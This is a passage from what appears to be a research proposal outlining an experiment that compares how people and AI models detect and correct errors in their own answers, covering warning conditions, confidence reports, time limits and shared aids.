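| The same, with a warning that the answer may be wrong | Whether a warning improves judgment or only increases doubt |
| A truthful verdict of "right" or "wrong" | Repair once detection is no longer needed |
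| The participant's own answer, presented as someone else's | Leniency toward one's own work |

The warning would have to appear with right and wrong answers equally often, so that participants don't benefit from changing every answer. Before changing an answer, participants would also state their confidence in it and whether they had found a specific error, which would help to distinguish detecting an error from guessing correctly on the second attempt.

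Giving people and models five minutes each would not give them equal opportunities, since a model can write thousands of words while a person reads the question. Researchers could instead test each participant under a tight limit and a generous one, and compare reviewing an answer with making a fresh attempt of the same length. Both sides should also have the same aids, such as written notes and a calculator.

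If people then corrected many more of their misunderstandings than models did, the proposal would have its first solid support. But this would show only that people correct themselves better. To link correction to understanding, researchers would also have to compare participants of the same kind with similar initial error rates, and check whether those with better explanations corrected more of their errors.
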